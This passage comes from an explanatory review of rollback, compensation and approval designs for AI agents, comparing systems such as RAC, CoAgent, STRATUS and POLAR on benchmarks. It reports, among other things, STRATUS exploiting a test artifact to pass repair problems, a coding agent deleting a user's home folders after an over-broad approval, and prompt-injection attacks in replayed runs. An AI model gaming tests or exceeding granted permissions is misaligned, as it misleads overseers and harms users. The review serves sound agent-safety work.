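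The approach has two weaknesses that the trip example does not show. First, RAC logs only the inputs and reply of each call. This is enough to cancel a flight, because the airline's reply includes the booking number, but not to restore a customer's old address if the tool that overwrote it replied only "done". Second, RAC stops and reports an error at the first compensation that fails. If the hotel's cancellation service were down, RAC would leave the flight booked too, even though the airline would have accepted a cancellation.

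RAC also reverses everything once a rollback starts, while SagaLLM tries to keep the parts of a plan that still make sense. Perera and colleagues argue that RAC has already tried retries and alternatives by then, so reversing only some steps and trying again is unlikely to succeed. Reversing everything is reasonable for a trip that makes no sense without a car, but much less so for an agent that has correctly updated 200 customer records and fails on the next one.

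### How RAC performed

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with three alternatives: a plain agent that looks at each result before choosing its next action, the same agent with written instructions on how to recover, and SagaLLM. They ran each problem three times, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models from 2025.

The easier problems came from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks.

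| Type of task | Plain agent | Agent with instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 82% | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Retail | 90% | 91% | 98% | 100% |
| Telecom | 45% | not reported | 100% | 99% |

These success rates include runs in which the agent handed the customer over to a person without leaving unwanted effects. In the telecom tasks, SagaLLM completed only 2% of the runs itself, while RAC completed 99%. RAC also used more *tokens* (the short pieces of text that models process and providers charge for) in those tasks, with 176,000 per task compared with SagaLLM's 100,000.

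REALM-Bench, the source of the harder problems, covers planning and scheduling. Nearly every method succeeded on five of its problems, but SagaLLM took far more time and tokens. On problem P5 it took nearly 11 minutes and 250,000 tokens, compared with 15 seconds and 10,000 tokens for RAC. On P6 its plans kept failing its own checks, so it ran 137 compensations, most of which Perera and colleagues consider unnecessary. The paper's figures for RAC on P6 conflict, with three successes out of three in one place and one out of three in another.

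All these problems warned the agent in advance about what might go wrong. Perera and colleagues therefore added three that did not:

- *P12*: the agent schedules jobs on three machines that sometimes break down for a short time, so retrying is enough.
- *P13*: the breakdowns are permanent, so the agent has to give up cleanly.
- *P14*: the agent books flights for three people, and the third booking always fails. It has to cancel the other two.

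They later ran GPT-5.4, a much stronger model from OpenAI, on these and some of the other problems. The table shows successes out of three runs, with Gemini's result before GPT-5.4's.

| Problem | Plain agent | Agent with instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P12 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| P13 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |
| P14 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |

P14 is the only one of the three designed to require several cancellations, and its results are the least conclusive. With Gemini, RAC succeeded in two runs and SagaLLM in one. If both methods had a true success rate of 50%, RAC would still come out ahead by chance in about a third of such comparisons. With GPT-5.4, no method succeeded. Perera and colleagues attribute the stronger model's worse results to hallucinations (details it made up), but say firm conclusions would need more runs.

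RAC's rollback procedure is ordinary code, but in these tests it usually relied on a language model to identify the compensations and their inputs. Perera and colleagues also tested a version with handwritten compensation pairs, which did about as well on most problems. They report no P14 result for that version, so it is unclear whether better pairs would have prevented the failures there.

The comparison with SagaLLM also needs caution because Perera and colleagues could not get its published code to run and received no reply from its developers. They rebuilt parts of it from the paper's description and published their version so that others could check it. Some of SagaLLM's failures may come from the rebuilt parts. Others came from the limits on planning rounds and tokens, but removing those limits for P13 did not help much. SagaLLM went through ten rounds of replanning, used five million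 tokens and ran about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before it failed.

A larger test was less favourable to compensation in general. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tested a simplified version of SagaLLM's list of compensations on τ²-bench, with six models and three types of task, and attempted 150 runs for each of the 18 combinations. The average score was higher than that of an agent with no protection in seven combinations and lower in 11. For the two models that did best without protection, it was lower in all three types of task. Several of the differences are small, and the score measures completed tasks, not prevented harm. Still, the results suggest that adding an undo mechanism can make a capable agent complete fewer tasks.

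### Tools with no known compensation

If RAC finds no compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This is correct for a fare search. But a tool with side effects can also lack a known compensation, because nobody has recorded one or because none exists.

Suppose the agent in the trip example also transferred a 200-dollar deposit to the hotel and emailed the customer's passport details to the rental company. When the car booking fails, RAC cancels the hotel and the flight. It finds no tool that recalls a bank transfer or an email, so it treats both calls like fare searches, as if they had no effect. The algorithm doesn't prompt the model to ask for the deposit back or warn the customer about the passport details. The assumption is therefore most likely to fail for actions that are hard to undo, which are the ones that most need a person's attention.

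The draft registry by Waghmare and Sufi gives a rough idea of how often this could happen. If RAC found no compensation for any of the tools that the registry lists as neither restorable nor compensable, its assumption would be wrong for nearly a third of them.

Perera and colleagues call this a simplifying assumption. They argue that a runtime that raised an error whenever it lacked a compensation would interfere with ordinary work, because even a command that prints a line of text has no inverse. They add that no compensation system can help with an action that cannot be undone. For future work, they suggest letting the user decide or asking a language model whether a tool has side effects.

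The defence justifies RAC's decision not to block such calls, but not its decision to leave them out of its summary. A runtime could assume that every tool without MCP's read-only label has effects, allow the call, and list the call as not reversed after a rollback. Some of the listed calls would be harmless, but a person can dismiss those in seconds.

### The tool's builder supplies the inverse

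Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, argue that it is often too late to look for an undo once an action has destroyed the old data. Their system therefore requires the builder of every tool that changes something to write it in three parts:

- *Prepare* runs just before the action and saves whatever the undo will need. For a tool that deletes a database, it copies the tables and their contents.
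- *Execute* performs the action.
- *Reverse* uses the saved data to restore the earlier state. The runtime can run it at any time until the agent's work is final, without consulting the model.

This solves the overwritten address problem, because the prepare part saves the old address. It also lets the builder test the reverse part before any agent uses the tool. The builder marks as unrecoverable any tool that cannot be reversed, such as one that makes a payment or sends outside email. When several agents are working, the runtime puts them in order and blocks an agent's unrecoverable call until every agent ahead of it has finished.

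That delay protects against conflicts between agents, but not against an agent's own mistake. An agent with no other agent ahead of it can send a wrong payment immediately. The system also deletes the saved data when the agent's work becomes final, so the reverse part can't undo a mistake discovered the next day.

Nobody could rewrite in three parts every command an agent might run, so Lyu and colleagues give the job to another AI agent, the ToolSmith. When a working agent needs a tool that doesn't exist, the ToolSmith writes one with all three parts. The ToolSmith can read the system but not change it.

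Lyu and colleagues tested this on 71 tasks from AIOpsLab, in which agents find and repair faults in simulated cloud services. The ToolSmith began with no tools and ended with 25, half of them written within the first 13 tasks. Twelve of the tools changed something, and the ToolSmith wrote a reverse for each. Agents with these tools completed 63 tasks, compared with 45 for an agent that could type any command, and took 20% less time. Lyu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the tools' guidance on what to check. The result shows that requiring a reverse need not make agents less useful, but not how reliably the 12 reverses restore the earlier state.

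*ANI-Gamut* (2026) reports a pilot with agents that configure computer networks. Its developers wrote and checked a transaction procedure once and built it into the tools, so the agents did not have to work it out in each run. Higher-level tools made the agents more reliable, but the rate of collateral damage stayed the same. The network already kept customers separate, and agents that ran into trouble abandoned the task instead of damaging another customer's connection. The pilot used one model and four to 20 runs per setting.

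### Undoing failed repairs to a cloud system

None of these tests isolates the effect of undo, because the methods they compare also differ in other ways. The clearest measurement comes from *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a group of agents that repairs faults in cloud services. One agent detects the fault, another diagnoses it, and a third attempts a repair of at most 20 commands. Before the attempt, the system records the current state and calculates a severity score from the number of alerts, broken service commitments and unhealthy machines. If the score is higher afterwards, an undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest; otherwise, the repair stands.

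The undo agent works through a list of recorded states and has the cloud software return to each one. Despite its name, it makes no decisions of its own. If a command has no undo, the system rejects it or substitutes a less destructive one, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

A repair can make things worse before it makes them better. In one of the paper's examples, the score rises from 12 to 18 while the system moves programs to other machines, then falls to 9, and the repair is kept. In another, a faulty program version raises the score from 15 to 30, and the undo brings it back to 15. Chen and colleagues prove that no completed attempt can leave the score higher than it was at the start, because every attempt either passes the check or returns to the recorded state. The proof assumes that the undo restores that state exactly, which they acknowledge is difficult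 for an application's own data and for dealings with outside systems. The score also excludes any damage that triggers no alert, such as the loss of old orders deleted by a repair.

One experiment measured the value of undo by removing parts of the system and running it on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
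|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 1 minute | 0.16 dollars |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 of 13 | 20 minutes | 0.93 dollars |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 of 13 | 14 minutes | 0.88 dollars |

Repeating an attempt helped little unless the system first removed the effects of the failed one. The best competing agent solved six of the 13. The sample is small, but the difference between three and nine is large, and both versions used the same model and tools.

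A second benchmark, ITBench, gives weaker evidence. STRATUS solved nine of its 18 repair problems (50%), compared with about 9% for the benchmark's own agent. But Chen and colleagues found that in eight problems STRATUS had exploited the fact that the test's artificial fault disappeared when the affected program restarted. They warn that restarting may not work for a lasting fault, such as a wrong setting. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey of research on cloud systems, notes a wider shortage of realistic evidence and found only one study of agent applications in production use.

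### Several agents at once

STRATUS lets only one agent change the system at a time. This avoids a serious problem that arises when several agents act together, which is that undoing one agent's step can invalidate what another has done. Suppose one agent books a flight that lands at 23:00, and a second agent reads the arrival time, books a hotel with a late check-in and orders a taxi. If the first agent then cancels the flight, the hotel and taxi will still be booked even if it reverses every step in its own log, because the second agent's bookings aren't in that log.

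To find the affected steps, the runtime has to record what each agent read as well as what it changed. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, tested a runtime that does this and cancels any work based on a withdrawn step. Tests with three model families produced 120 sessions in which a supervising agent withdrew a plan that other agents had relied on. The dependent work remained in all 120 without this protection and in none with it. But Khan points out that dependent work can be cancelled only if it can be undone, which rules out cases where the second agent has already sent an email or made a payment.

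Agents can also interfere with each other when none of them undoes anything. In a test by Lyu and colleagues, several services on a cloud system were running a faulty version of their software. One agent had to repair them all. A second agent had to prepare a canary release for one of the services by creating a copy that ran the same version as the original. The repairing agent listed the faulty services before the copy existed, and the second agent read the version number before the repair. Both reported success, but the copy was running the faulty version and would have failed when it began to receive customers' requests.

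If the agents had worked one after the other, in either order, the copy would have ended up with the correct version. Lyu and colleagues compared several ways to get the same result while both agents worked at once.

| Method | Time | Version on the copy | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50 seconds | correct | |
| No coordination | 32 seconds | faulty | each agent relied on outdated information |
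| Locks | 53 seconds | correct | each agent waited for the other, so the runtime restarted one |
| Check for conflicts at the end | 64 seconds | correct | one agent had to repeat all its work |
| CoAgent | 33 seconds | correct | the second agent learned of the repair and changed one setting |

CoAgent orders the agents before they start. When one agent changes something that a later agent has read, the runtime notifies the later agent, whose model decides whether the change matters and corrects only what depended on the old information. If two agents change the same thing in the wrong order, the runtime resolves it without a model's judgement. It uses the tools' reverse operations to undo the later agent's change, applies the earlier agent's, and then processes the later one again.

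Across ten pairs of conflicting tasks, with ten runs of each, uncoordinated agents produced an acceptable result only 13% of the time. Lyu and colleagues chose the pairs because they would conflict, so this figure does not indicate how often agents interfere in ordinary use. CoAgent's results were about 5% below those of agents working one after the other, but it finished 1.4 times as fast. In the five runs that accounted for the difference in results, an agent received a notice and wrongly decided that it didn't matter. CoAgent depends on every change passing through its runtime. If someone edits a setting by hand, no agent receives a notice, and a later undo could erase the edit.

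This division of work suggests that the model and the runtime are good at different parts of recovery. A model can judge whether a new arrival time makes a hotel unsuitable, which can't be determined from a log. The runtime can keep a complete record and reverse changes in the right order, which models often fail to do.

### An experiment that would decide between them

The four systems are more alike than their designers' arguments suggest. All of them use ordinary software to run the undo, and they differ mainly in who writes the undo and when.

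| System | Who writes the undo | When |
|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | a language model | while it plans the task |
| RAC | the developer of the agent or the tool, or else a language model | before the task, or after a failure |
| CoAgent | the tool's builder, who may be an AI agent | when the tool is built |
| STRATUS | its designers, using states recorded by the system | before the task, with each state saved just before a change |

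Perera and colleagues changed both the compensations and the procedure for running them, so RAC may have beaten SagaLLM because of either change, or because it replanned less. A decisive experiment would keep the agent, its tools and the software that runs the undo the same, and change only the source of the compensations. One group of runs would use compensations that the model writes while planning, another would use those it works out from the log after a failure, and a third would use inverses supplied by the tools' builders. A further group, in which the model both writes and runs the undo, would test whether the separate software is needed at all. There is a serious possibility that it isn't, since GPT-5.4 handled P13 in all three runs without any.

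The tools should include the cases on which the three answers are likely to differ:

- a booking with a documented cancellation, which all of them should handle;
- a booking with a cancellation that nobody has documented, which favours a model;
- a change to a customer's address, for which the builder's tool would save the old value;
- an email or a transfer that nobody can recall, which should at least appear in the final report.

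The researchers would make the task fail after each step in turn, sometimes by crashing the agent. In some runs, they would also let a second agent act on the results. A hidden ledger, like the one in Li's tests of duplicate actions, would record what really happened. The researchers could then count the reversible effects that were not undone, the later work that an undo destroyed, and the irreversible effects missing from the report.

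Three runs per problem would not be enough. If two methods had true success rates of two-thirds and one-third, researchers would need about 35 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about 430 runs of each to distinguish 95% from 90%. That many runs would be practical with simulated services, since even RAC's longest P14 runs took little more than a minute.

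If builders' inverses did better than a model's compensations only on overwritten data, builders could write them just for tools that overwrite or delete and leave the rest to the runtime. If a strong model's compensations worked as well as builders' inverses on every kind of tool, there would be little reason to pay people to write inverses. Until someone runs an experiment comparing the two, the safest arrangement is for builders to supply the inverse, ordinary software to run it, and the model to propose a compensation only when a tool has no inverse.

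## Whether every step of an agent's plan should need an undo path

Tool builders can write an inverse for a file edit or a hotel booking, but not for a settled bank transfer or a leaked passport. A runtime therefore needs a policy for steps that have no *undo path*, which is a declared way to reverse or compensate for a step, along with the data, permissions and time needed to do so. RAC allows these steps, and CoAgent only delays them until other agents finish. Some researchers want stricter policies, while others doubt that an undo is the right thing to require.

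### Four views of the requirement

The strictest view is that an agent should change nothing within its system's reach unless the system can change it back. *Parallax* makes this one of four principles that every implementation of its design must follow. The paper argues that any check will sometimes approve a harmful action, and that a copy saved beforehand limits the damage. It recommends human approval for irreversible actions outside the system, such as sending an email. If nobody answers a request within five minutes, the software refuses the action by default.

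Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, objects that existing access-control software can only allow or deny a request. Tallam's proposed design can also pause the agent, escalate to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the request, defer it, or roll back an effect the agent has already committed. Rollback is available only if the effect has an undo path, so a company that wants to rely on rollback has to provide one.

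Other researchers prefer to grade actions and set a threshold. Under Waghmare and Sufi's suggested policy, an agent may make a restorable change on its own and tell the user afterwards. It must ask before a compensable action, unless the user has approved a budget for such actions. It must always ask before an action that is hard to recover from, and it may never take an irreversible one without explicit authorisation.

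POLAR, the system that Kang and colleagues built, uses a score instead of classes:

1. Somebody who knows the tools records how to undo each one, how confident they are in that undo, and how much it would lose, for example in cancellation fees.
2. Before the agent changes anything, the software searches these records for a complete sequence of undo steps.
3. It scores each step from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores the recorded confidence *w*, a compensation scores *w*(1 − *l*), where *l* is the loss, and an irreversible action scores 0.
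4. The sequence gets the score of its weakest step. The software refuses the call if that score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence.

A booking with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1 scores 0.855, so the agent may make it. With a loss of 0.2, it would score 0.76 and the software would refuse it. A non-refundable flight scores 0.

A more permissive view allows irreversible steps but puts them last, after all the checks. Zhai and colleagues recommend deferring them as one way to make an agent's work easier to change. They tested timing with a scripted stand-in for a language model, changing the user's instructions at four points in a task. A change that arrived before any compensable or irreversible action wasted no completed steps. Just after the first such action, their method discarded an average of 0.49 steps, compared with 5.33 for restarting the whole task. After the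 last one, the averages were 2.10 and 7.67. Deferral also lets a person inspect more finished work before anything becomes final.

Bhatia and Neuman doubt that an undo is what the user needs most. In their apartment example, the holding deposit has to be paid before the checks on the tenant because it takes the apartment off the market, and no compensation can return it. When the agency demanded too much data, a person could have negotiated, or given up some privacy to save the money, but the security software offered no such choice. Bhatia and Neuman argue that the system should let the user decide, based on a short summary of what is complete, undone, pending and irreversible. They still want compensations where possible, and would attach each one to the permission that the agent passes on, so that another company's agent would receive the remedy along with the authority to act.

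Bhatia and Neuman also worry that easy undo will make people careless. If mistakes are easy to reverse, developers may let agents act on weaker evidence of what the user wants, to avoid interrupting them. Agents would then also guess more often about steps that can't be undone. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) raises a similar concern about users, who may monitor their agents less closely if somebody else bears the cost of rolling back mistakes. Economists call this moral hazard. Bhatia and Neuman present their concern as a hypothesis that nobody has measured in agents, and note that researchers still dispute whether seat belts encourage risky driving. They propose counting every rollback against the reputation of the agent that made it necessary, much as aviation safety programmes record near misses.

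### What graded gates achieved in tests

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on τ²-bench, the simulated customer service tasks that Perera and colleagues also used to test RAC. The table shows how much POLAR changed each model's average score, which can range from 0 to 1.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.11 | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.18 | +0.03 | +0.05 |
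| Nemotron 9B | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +0.11 | −0.03 | 0.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −0.07 | −0.24 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.06 |

The score improved in eight of the 18 combinations. The four weaker models did better on airline tasks, but the two strongest did worse there and much worse on retail tasks. Part of the reason may be that POLAR treated returns and exchanges as irreversible, because they have effects outside the shop's system. It refused 150 attempts by GPT-OSS-120B to return a customer's order, although customers who ask for a return usually want it. Nobody labelled the refused calls as harmful or harmless, so the test can't measure how much damage POLAR prevented.

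Even the airline gains may have little to do with undo. In a test with Qwen3-8B, Kang and colleagues restricted POLAR to exact inverses. The airline tools had no recorded exact inverses, so POLAR refused almost every change. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system in the same set of tests. A weak agent makes many wrong changes, so blocking nearly all its changes may help as much as looking for a way to undo them.

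The threshold also matters a lot for some tools. In one set of recorded airline decisions where the software had found at least one possible undo, 37% had one that scored 0.80 or more. All would have passed at a threshold of 0.50, and 18% at 0.85. The same changes in threshold made almost no difference for telecom.

Waghmare and Sufi tested their classes by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, on simulated tasks. In 949 of the runs, the agent encountered instructions planted by an attacker. The attack succeeded in 47 of these, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of the 47. They worked out which actions each policy would have held for approval.

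| Policy | Attack actions held, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about severe actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about every action that is not a read | 18 | 1,895 |
| Waghmare and Sufi's gate | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same gate, with web pages treated as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The gate held all 29 attack actions, 11 more than the simple read/write rule, with only nine more requests. It caught those 11 because it counts fetching a web page as a possible leak once an agent has read any data. Without that assumption, the five classes caught no more attacks than the read/write rule. The improvement therefore came from tracking what the agent had read, not from judging how reversible its actions were.

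Undo did little to reduce the number of approval requests, either. Waghmare and Sufi also simulated a version that saved a copy before suitable file changes and allowed them without approval. It removed one request from the ordinary runs, because few of the agent's actions were suitable file changes.

### Whether people read what they approve

Approval only protects people if the reviewer reads the request. Of the 770 ordinary tasks in the replay that the agent had originally completed, only 119 would have finished under the gate without an approval request. The 1,904 requests would take a reviewer almost 16 hours at 30 seconds each. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a reviewer who approves everything will be right 99.9% of the time and have little reason to read more carefully.

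Bhatia and Neuman cite research in which people often ignored security warnings, and they expect that constant approval requests will train users to approve without thinking. An attacker could encourage this habit by triggering many harmless requests before the harmful one. The design in *Parallax* limits the rate of requests for this reason.

*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) examined public reports about 50 agent systems. In 22 reports, somebody had relied on human approval or interruption. Seven of these runs recovered fully, nine failed, and six had partial or unclear outcomes. Some users stopped an agent that was stuck in a loop. One user of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, clicked "allow always" to approve a package installation that had got stuck, but the button covered far more than the installation, and the user then watched the agent delete the contents of their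 home folders.

People mostly file such reports when something breaks, so seven and nine are not success and failure rates. The reports also describe what happened to the run, not how carefully anyone read the request. A company could measure that directly by mixing in test requests that a careful reader would reject, such as a flight on the wrong date, and comparing reviewers who receive five requests a day with those who receive 50.

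Asking reviewers to check fewer requests may be safer. Suppose they catch 90% of harmful requests when they see five a day, but only 40% when they see 50. If a policy sends them only five of the 50, and those five include 80% of the harmful requests, they will stop 72% of the harmful requests (0.8 × 0.9), compared with 40% if they review all 50.

### A rule that software can check

A saga's pivot step, after which the task can only go forward, is a natural place for one careful approval. An agent runtime could accept a plan if it meets three conditions:

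- Before the pivot, every step that changes something names a compensation, the data and permission it needs, and the time at which it stops working.
- A person approves the pivot before the agent takes it.
- Every step after the pivot is retriable.

Ordinary software can check these conditions without using a language model to judge whether the plan seems safe. Before the agent acts, the runtime can detect a step that has no compensation in the plan, or one whose compensation the agent has no permission to run.

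Each item in the first condition guards against a particular failure. RAC could not restore an overwritten address because its log did not contain the old one, so the plan has to name the data. Companies may give an agent a key that can make bookings but not cancel them, so the plan has to name the permission. It also has to state the expiry, because a free cancellation may become expensive overnight.

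The expiry also gives the person a deadline. If the earliest compensation stops working at time *e*, and running all the compensations takes time *c*, the person has to answer before *e* − *c*. After that, a refusal may come too late for the agent to undo the earlier steps.

Some agents choose each step only after seeing the result of the last one, so they have no complete plan to check. The runtime can instead apply the rule as the agent works. It allows steps that have an undo path until the agent requests one that doesn't. It treats that step as the pivot, asks a person to approve it, and from then on allows only retriable steps. But the person has to decide whether to approve the pivot without knowing what the agent will do next.

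### Applying the rule to a trip

A customer asks an agent to book three days in Lisbon with a car. The agent plans the steps in the order a traveller might think of them.

| Step | Undo path | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up flights, rooms and cars | none needed | |
| 2. Buy a non-refundable flight for 300 dollars | none | |
| 3. Book a hotel room | cancel it, using the booking number | Tuesday, 18:00 |
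| 4. Email the customer's driving licence to the rental company | none | |
| 5. Reserve a car | cancel it, using the reservation number | Wednesday, 12:00 |
| 6. Email the itinerary to the customer's host in Lisbon | none | |

The plan fails the check. The flight has no undo path, so it has to be the pivot, but the hotel and the rental company can still refuse after the agent has bought the flight. The customer could end up with a 300-dollar ticket and nowhere to stay.

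Moving the flight to just before the final email solves this. The agent books the room, sends the licence, reserves the car, asks the customer to approve the flight and then buys it. If the rental company has no cars, the agent cancels the room and the customer has spent nothing. The email to the host can safely come last because the agent can resend it if the first attempt fails, using a key to prevent duplicates.

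Emailing the licence still breaks the rule. If the rental company receives it and then has no car, the company keeps a copy for a trip that may never happen. Sending the licence after booking the flight would be worse, because the company won't reserve a car without it and might refuse once the customer has paid for the ticket. The best solution is to find a rental company that checks licences at the counter, which removes the step. Otherwise, the customer can approve the email as an exception.

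The approval also has to arrive in time. Suppose the agent finishes its reservations at 16:00 on Tuesday and asks the customer about the flight. Cancelling the room and the car takes up to ten minutes, so the customer has to answer by 17:50. If there is no answer by then, the agent should cancel both reservations. A customer who was in a meeting until 19:00 loses no money but has to start again, perhaps at a higher fare. The approval should therefore state a maximum price as well as a deadline. If the customer approved 300 dollars and the fare has risen to 340, the agent needs to ask again.

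Even if the plan passes every check, the airline's reply to the purchase can get lost. It is then unclear whether the agent has passed the pivot, and the runtime has to find out whether the purchase went through before it can apply the right part of the rule.

### What the reversibility ratio leaves out

A simpler test might use Zhai and colleagues' reversibility ratio, ρ, which is the share of tools that are harmless or exactly reversible. The Lisbon plan uses seven tools: three for looking things up, and one each for buying the flight, booking the room, reserving the car and sending email. Only the three lookup tools qualify, so ρ is 3/7, or about 0.43.

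| Change | New ratio | Effect on the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Move the flight to just before the final email | 0.43 | much safer |
| Buy a refundable ticket with a cancellation fee | 0.43 | safer |
| Add tools for cancelling the room and the car | 0.33 | safer |
| Add seven lookup tools that the agent never uses | 0.71 | none |

Reordering leaves the ratio ρ unchanged because it depends only on the list of tools. The refundable ticket doesn't change ρ either, because compensable and irreversible actions count the same. But the two cancellation tools lower it. Cancelling a room has no exact inverse, since another guest may book the room before the agent can get it back.

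Zhai and colleagues intended ρ to predict how hard it is to adapt a task when the user's instructions change, not to approve individual plans. Even for that purpose, the share seems to matter less than whether the task includes any compensable action. In their tests with DeepSeek-V3, a separate model rated the results from 1 to 5 after the instructions changed. Their method's average rating was 3.70 when ρ was 1, 3.06 at 0.75, 2.84 at 0.5 and 2.92 at 0.25. Most of the drop came with the first few tools that lacked an exact inverse. The researchers designed each new instruction to contradict the agent's first compensable action, so one such action was enough to cause trouble.

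### Where the rule gives the wrong answer

Naming an undo for a step proves very little, because the undo may not work. In Waghmare and Sufi's database experiment, a plan that listed "delete the table" as the compensation would have passed a check for undo paths, although the deletion also destroyed a row somebody had added later. Hapuarachchi found similar failures in actual use. A user of Aider, a coding agent, ran its undo command on a bad edit and lost their own unsaved changes as well. In another coding agent, Kilo Code, the revert command undid the main agent's edits but not those of the agents working under it. Only one of 15 public reports of rollback described a full recovery, as did only one of 27 reports about resuming from a saved point. Successful recoveries probably go unreported, so the true recovery rates may be higher.

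The rule therefore also needs to require that somebody has tested the compensation. The builder can run it on a copy of the system, including a case where another person has made a later change, and record which version of the tool passed. The runtime can then reject a compensation that nobody has tested since the tool last changed.

Sometimes the irreversible step is the purpose of the task. If a user tells an agent to email a finished offer to a named client, the email is the pivot, and the rule makes the agent ask for permission to do what the user just requested. The runtime can avoid this by accepting the original instruction as approval if it specifies the recipient and the exact text. If the agent wrote the offer, the user hasn't seen it, so a separate approval is worthwhile.

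The apartment case is harder, because no order of steps satisfies the rule. The deposit has no undo path, so it has to be the pivot, but the agency can still reject the tenant afterwards. If the runtime blocked the plan, the agent could never help anyone rent an apartment on those terms. The runtime should instead explain the problem and let the user choose. If the deposit is 500 dollars and the user estimates a 10% chance of rejection, the expected loss is 50 dollars, which may be a reasonable price for securing the apartment. Bhatia and Neuman's argument is strongest here, and it supports sending a plan that fails the check to a person instead of refusing it automatically.

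A step can also be easy to reverse and still do serious harm. Suppose an agent switches off the payment page of a travel site that takes 120 bookings an hour. One command restores the page exactly, so the step passes the check. If nobody notices for half an hour, the site loses about 60 bookings, and switching the page back on does not recover them. Waghmare and Sufi warn that their classes do not replace judging severity or authority. A runtime needs separate limits, such as how much money an agent may spend and which live services it may stop.

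### How few systems offer an undo

Requiring an undo path is practical only if the tools provide one, and few currently do. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, but only 27, or about 6%, offered any way to roll back decisions that the stored information had affected. None reported how often recovery succeeded after the stored information became corrupted, or what resources it required.

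Ding and colleagues describe their counts as estimates, not a census. They searched specifically for work on rollback, so the share in the wider literature could be even smaller. Most of the works concern an agent's memory, so the figure is weak evidence about tools for booking hotels or moving money.

Hapuarachchi's results are more relevant to such tools. Of 38 agent systems built for practical use, 34 at least documented some way to roll back the agent's own changes, such as file edits. None offered compensation for what an agent had done in outside systems. Six of the 12 research systems at least documented such compensation, and three had measured how it performed. Hapuarachchi found no public report of anyone using it in real work. Hapuarachchi helped develop RAC, one of the research systems. Language models made the initial classifications, and Hapuarachchi checked them. The count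 would also omit any capability that nobody has described publicly.

Hotels and rental companies already accept cancellations, so much of what is missing is a declaration that software can read. Without one, a runtime that enforced the rule would send even a refundable hotel booking to a person for approval. Builders could reduce these requests most quickly by first adding declarations to the tools that agents use most. Until they do, strict enforcement would produce so many approval requests that people would stop reading them.
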